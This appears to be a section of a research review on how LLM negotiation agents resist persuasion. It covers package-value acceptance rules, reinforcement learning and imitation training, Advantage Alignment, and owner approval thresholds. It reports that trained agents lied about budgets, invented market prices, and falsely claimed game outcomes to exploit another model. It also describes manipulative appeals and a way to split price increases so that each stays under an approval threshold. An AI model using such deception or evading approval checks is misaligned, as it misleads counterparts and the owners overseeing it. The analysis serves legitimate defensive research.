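A rule that ignores persuasion also ignores useful information. Suppose the seller writes in the fifth round that its van will pass on Thursday, and offers a price of $95 with delivery that day. A buyer's agent whose rule uses only prices compares the $95 with its own offer of $90 and refuses. It accepts in the eighth round, when its own offer reaches $96, after both sides have paid for three more rounds. If the seller doesn't mention the van, the agent doesn't ask about delivery, and the $10 saving is lost.

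One remedy is to have the rule judge the whole package. The owner states in advance what each term is worth, and the rule accepts an offer if the firm's total gain is at least what its schedule requires in that round. In the tenth round, the schedule requires the $20 that the firm would gain at a price of $100:

| Seller's offer | Firm's gain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| $108 | $12 | Refuse |
| $108 "to solve our common problem" | $12 | Refuse |
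| $108 with a warranty worth $10 to the firm | $22 | Accept |

The language model could then read the messages, ask about delivery, and enter new terms, but the seller's words alone would not change an offer's value. The owner has to set the value of each term beforehand, because a model that can decide a quick deal is worth $10 can also accept $108. Nguyen and colleagues mention negotiating over several issues, such as pickup times and payment terms, as a natural extension of their rule.

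*FishBargain* (2025) takes a different approach to helping sellers on an online flea market. A language model chooses the agent's next action, such as answering a question or agreeing a deal, based on the product information, the conversation and both sides' offers. The agent can therefore use anything helpful that a buyer says, but a persuasive message can also influence its decision.

### Rewarding a model for the money it keeps

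Training can change how the model itself bargains. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer with reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts a task and becomes more likely to do what earned a high reward. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, and it negotiated against an untrained copy acting as the seller. They used 802 products from Amazon for training and 128 others for testing. The buyer could send at most six messages per negotiation.

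A deal earned the buyer a reward of (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost), which is its share of the surplus. A failed negotiation earned 0, and an offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. For some products, the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, and then the best result was to walk away. In the monitor example, the rewards would be:

| Price | Reward |
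|---|---|
| $92 | 0.7 |
| $100 | 0.5 |
| $108 | 0.3 |
| $120 | 0 |

Agreeing to $108 instead of $100 lowers the agent's reward by 0.2, and the seller's extra $8 adds nothing to it. In effect, the reward sets the other-regarding weight (λ) to 0.

The buyer negotiated over each product eight times, and the training method favoured the attempts that did better than average for that product. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. These led to deadlock, so it made them less extreme, and later it became aggressive again without losing many deals. When it negotiated for the same cologne after training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and got the bottle at that price.

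Liu and colleagues also tested the trained buyer against sellers with new instructions. The begging seller was to be sad and desperate and to plead at every turn. The insulting one used threats and harsh language, and the unyielding one was to refuse nearly every offer. None of the three used the language of a common problem:

| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's reward | GPT-5.4's deals |
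|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.402 | 91.8% |
| Begging | 0.695 | 76.6% | 0.380 | 89.3% |
| Insulting | 0.499 | 73.2% | 0.227 | 63.7% |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | 40.0% | 0.026 | 6.6% |

GPT-5.4, which used high reasoning and had no special training, earned far less than the trained buyer when the seller begged (0.380 compared with 0.695). Liu and colleagues attribute the other models' weaker results to "artificial empathy". But in the first row of the table, GPT-5.4 earned almost as little from the ordinary seller, which suggests another explanation. Begging hardly affected it, and its small decline could be due to chance. Begging reduced the trained buyer's earnings more, mainly through lost deals. Training clearly produced a tougher bargainer, but these results don't show that it made the model more resistant to pity.

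The paper's figures are not entirely consistent. A summary table gives GPT-5.4 only 0.126 against the insulting seller and −0.001 against the unyielding one. The trained buyer's rewards against the three difficult sellers also look too high. For example, it closed 77 percent of deals with the begging seller and reportedly kept 70 percent of the surplus in those deals, so its reward should be at most about 0.54, not 0.695. Correcting this would reduce its lead over GPT-5.4 but not eliminate it.

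The trained buyer also earned more from a GPT-5.4 seller, which was not used in its training, than a GPT-5.4 buyer did (0.408 compared with 0.182). But it reached a deal in only 75 percent of those negotiations, compared with 91 percent for the GPT-5.4 buyer. A firm that urgently needs the monitor might prefer the GPT-5.4 buyer.

Training may also make an agent less honest. The trained buyer told the cologne seller that it could go no higher than $30, although its budget was $56. It also said it had a "tight budget", a phrase that appears in the example message in its instructions. *Used Car Salesbots?* reported that rewarding agents for their results can make them less honest. An owner may not want an agent that misleads suppliers.

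This training should help against the part of the shared-problem claim that relies on sympathy for the seller. It is less likely to help against an exaggerated cost of delay, which can mislead even an agent with λ = 0. In Liu and colleagues' training, the buyer lost nothing from an extra round unless the negotiation ran out of turns, so it got no practice in judging claims about the cost of delay.

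### Imitation can teach the wrong kind of agreeableness

Developers often begin with a cheaper method, training a model to imitate good examples. Hua and colleagues at Microsoft compared imitation with reinforcement learning in their system SocialRL. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to negotiate in six settings, including second-hand purchases, a job offer and meeting scheduling.

One setting, CaSiNo, has two campers divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each camper has private priorities. In one game, the untrained model asked for all three food packages and dropped to a single one after one refusal. Hua and colleagues counted how often the model conceded too much, and how often it strongly protected its own interests:

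| Training | Conceded too much | Strongly protected its interests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Imitation | 29.4% | Not stated |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 24.2% |

Training by imitation made the problem worse. Hua and colleagues suggest that it can teach a model to be agreeable without teaching it how much to give away. The model trained by reinforcement learning mainly conceded the packages it needed least and insisted, for instance, on at least two food packages. However, its improvement over the untrained model is modest, and Hua and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

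Imitation can also help an agent. When buying second-hand goods, the untrained model usually opened at its target price, and only 3 percent of its opening offers were lower. Imitation raised this share to 71 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78 percent. Imitation also taught the model to keep its target private, which it had mentioned in more than half of its messages before training. Hua and colleagues found that the model needed examples to imitate before reinforcement learning, because it rarely opened low on its own and so could not learn from the reward.

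In one of these sales, the seller listed an item at $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250, and paid $190.

SocialRL has an advantage over a price formula because it can learn to trade some terms for others. In the job negotiations, the trained model held on to the position, workplace and company it wanted and bargained over salary and holiday. In settings like this, the reward depends only on the agent's own result, measured against what it would get from a fair and efficient deal. The reward rises most steeply around that point, so falling below a fair deal lowers it more than taking the last of the surplus would raise it. This could suit an owner who wants to resist exploitation without taking as much as possible from every supplier.

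After training, the agents used courteous language in 59 percent of their CaSiNo messages, up from 16 percent, and firm statements such as "final offer" in 11 percent, up from 1 percent. A model can therefore stay friendly while conceding less.

Hua and colleagues also found some costs:

- **False claims:** The model learned to cite market prices that nobody had given it. Some of these were made up.
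- **Fewer agreements:** After training for scheduling, the agent arranged a meeting in 74 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for a version trained only to buy goods. But it got its owner's best slot more than twice as often.
- **Poor transfer:** Training for scheduling almost halved the model's score in second-hand sales, from 0.318 to 0.167. Training on another buying task raised it to 0.502.

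The last result is a reason for caution about the $108 demand. If learning to protect its owner in one setting can make a model worse at it in another, an owner can't assume that a model that resists ordinary haggling will also resist a claim about a common problem. Hua and colleagues did not test counterparts that used deliberate manipulation. The resistance of the model distilled from Grok's refusals may not carry over to other settings either, because that model learned only to keep its $100.

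### Cooperating only while the other side does

Rewarding an agent only for its own gain may remove the cooperative disposition that made it useful. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tried to keep models cooperative while making them less exploitable. They first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made every model family they tried greedy in repeated games where both players would do better by cooperating.

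They then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with a method called Advantage Alignment. The "advantage" of a move is how much better than average it turned out. Ordinary training reinforces moves with a high advantage for the agent itself. This method adds a second term, which in simplified form gives:

training signal = own advantage now + b × (sum of own recent advantages) × (other side's advantage now)

The constant b sets the strength of the second term. Suppose b is 1 and a generous move loses the agent 1 point but gains the other side 3. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the signal is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and training reinforces the move. If they add up to −2, the signal is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and training discourages it. The sum of recent advantages works somewhat like a λ that rises when the agent has been doing well and falls below zero when it has not.

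Piche and colleagues tested the method in Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sees only their own hand, so the two exchange messages before each claims a number of coins. Both hands and both claims become public after the round. The players earn the most over time if they tell the truth and always give the coins to the one who values them more.

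| Training | Average score with a similar agent | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the two players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| For the agent's own total | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

An agent trained to maximize the players' combined score (λ = 1) lost most of its gain to a greedy opponent. The Advantage Alignment agent kept much of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to a greedy opponent. However, it also exploited agents that always cooperated, scoring 44.9 to their 37.1. It had learned self-interested reciprocity rather than concern for the other side.

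Another experiment comes close to a false appeal to the common interest. Piche and colleagues trained a greedy agent against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B with low reasoning effort. The greedy agent learned to lie about which hand had won, sometimes claiming that scissors beat rock. It then argued that it valued the coins more, so GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals, and its score fell as the greedy agent's rose.

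The argument worked because giving the coins to whoever values them more is best for both players over time. The greedy agent used that shared goal to justify a demand that benefited only itself. Unlike the seller's message about $108, the argument also relied on a false statement that GPT-OSS-120B could have checked against the rules. When Piche and colleagues trained another greedy agent against the Advantage Alignment agent, the greedy agent failed to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

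The defence depends on meeting the same counterpart again and finding out what that counterpart did. The firm might manage this with a supplier it uses every month, if it compares the supplier's past claims about delay with what later happened. In a single purchase, the seller has the $8 before the agent can respond, and if the seller's costs never become known, the agent may never learn that it was exploited.

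The method is also hard to apply reliably. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, a model from a different family, all three runs broke down.

### Warning the agent or asking the owner

Related experiments suggest that telling an agent to beware of appeals to a common interest may not be enough to protect it. Piche and colleagues wrote prompts telling an untrained model to answer cooperation with cooperation and greed with greed. The prompts worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

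Prompting a small model to reason about its counterpart can make it perform worse. Hua and colleagues told the untrained Qwen3-4B to infer what the other side wanted and predict its next move before acting, and its average score fell from 0.454 to 0.353. When they instead trained the model on examples of the same reasoning, the score rose to 0.546. Such a prompt may work better with larger models.

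A warning should specify what to do as well as what to notice, as Sarker and colleagues' trust experiment suggested. "Don't raise the price unless the seller adds something of value" is more useful than "watch out for manipulation", but code can enforce such a rule more reliably than a prompt.

The owner could also require approval for large concessions. If the threshold is $5, the agent has to ask before it raises its offer from $100 to $108. The seller could avoid this by asking for two $4 increases. The code should therefore add up all the increases for which the firm got nothing in return, starting from a price set outside the talks.

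An owner who sees only the seller's message can fall for the tactic too, because they are judging the same appeal as the agent. The transfer is much easier to see if the request for approval reads "the price rises by $8 and the terms stay the same."

Approval also takes time. If waiting for an answer costs the firm $2, asking about the $8 is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-four chance of bringing the price back to $100. The chance must be higher if the seller might leave in the meantime. Liang and Xu pointed out that human review is a main source of real delay, so the seller's complaint about delay may be nearly baseless until the firm requires a person to approve the price.
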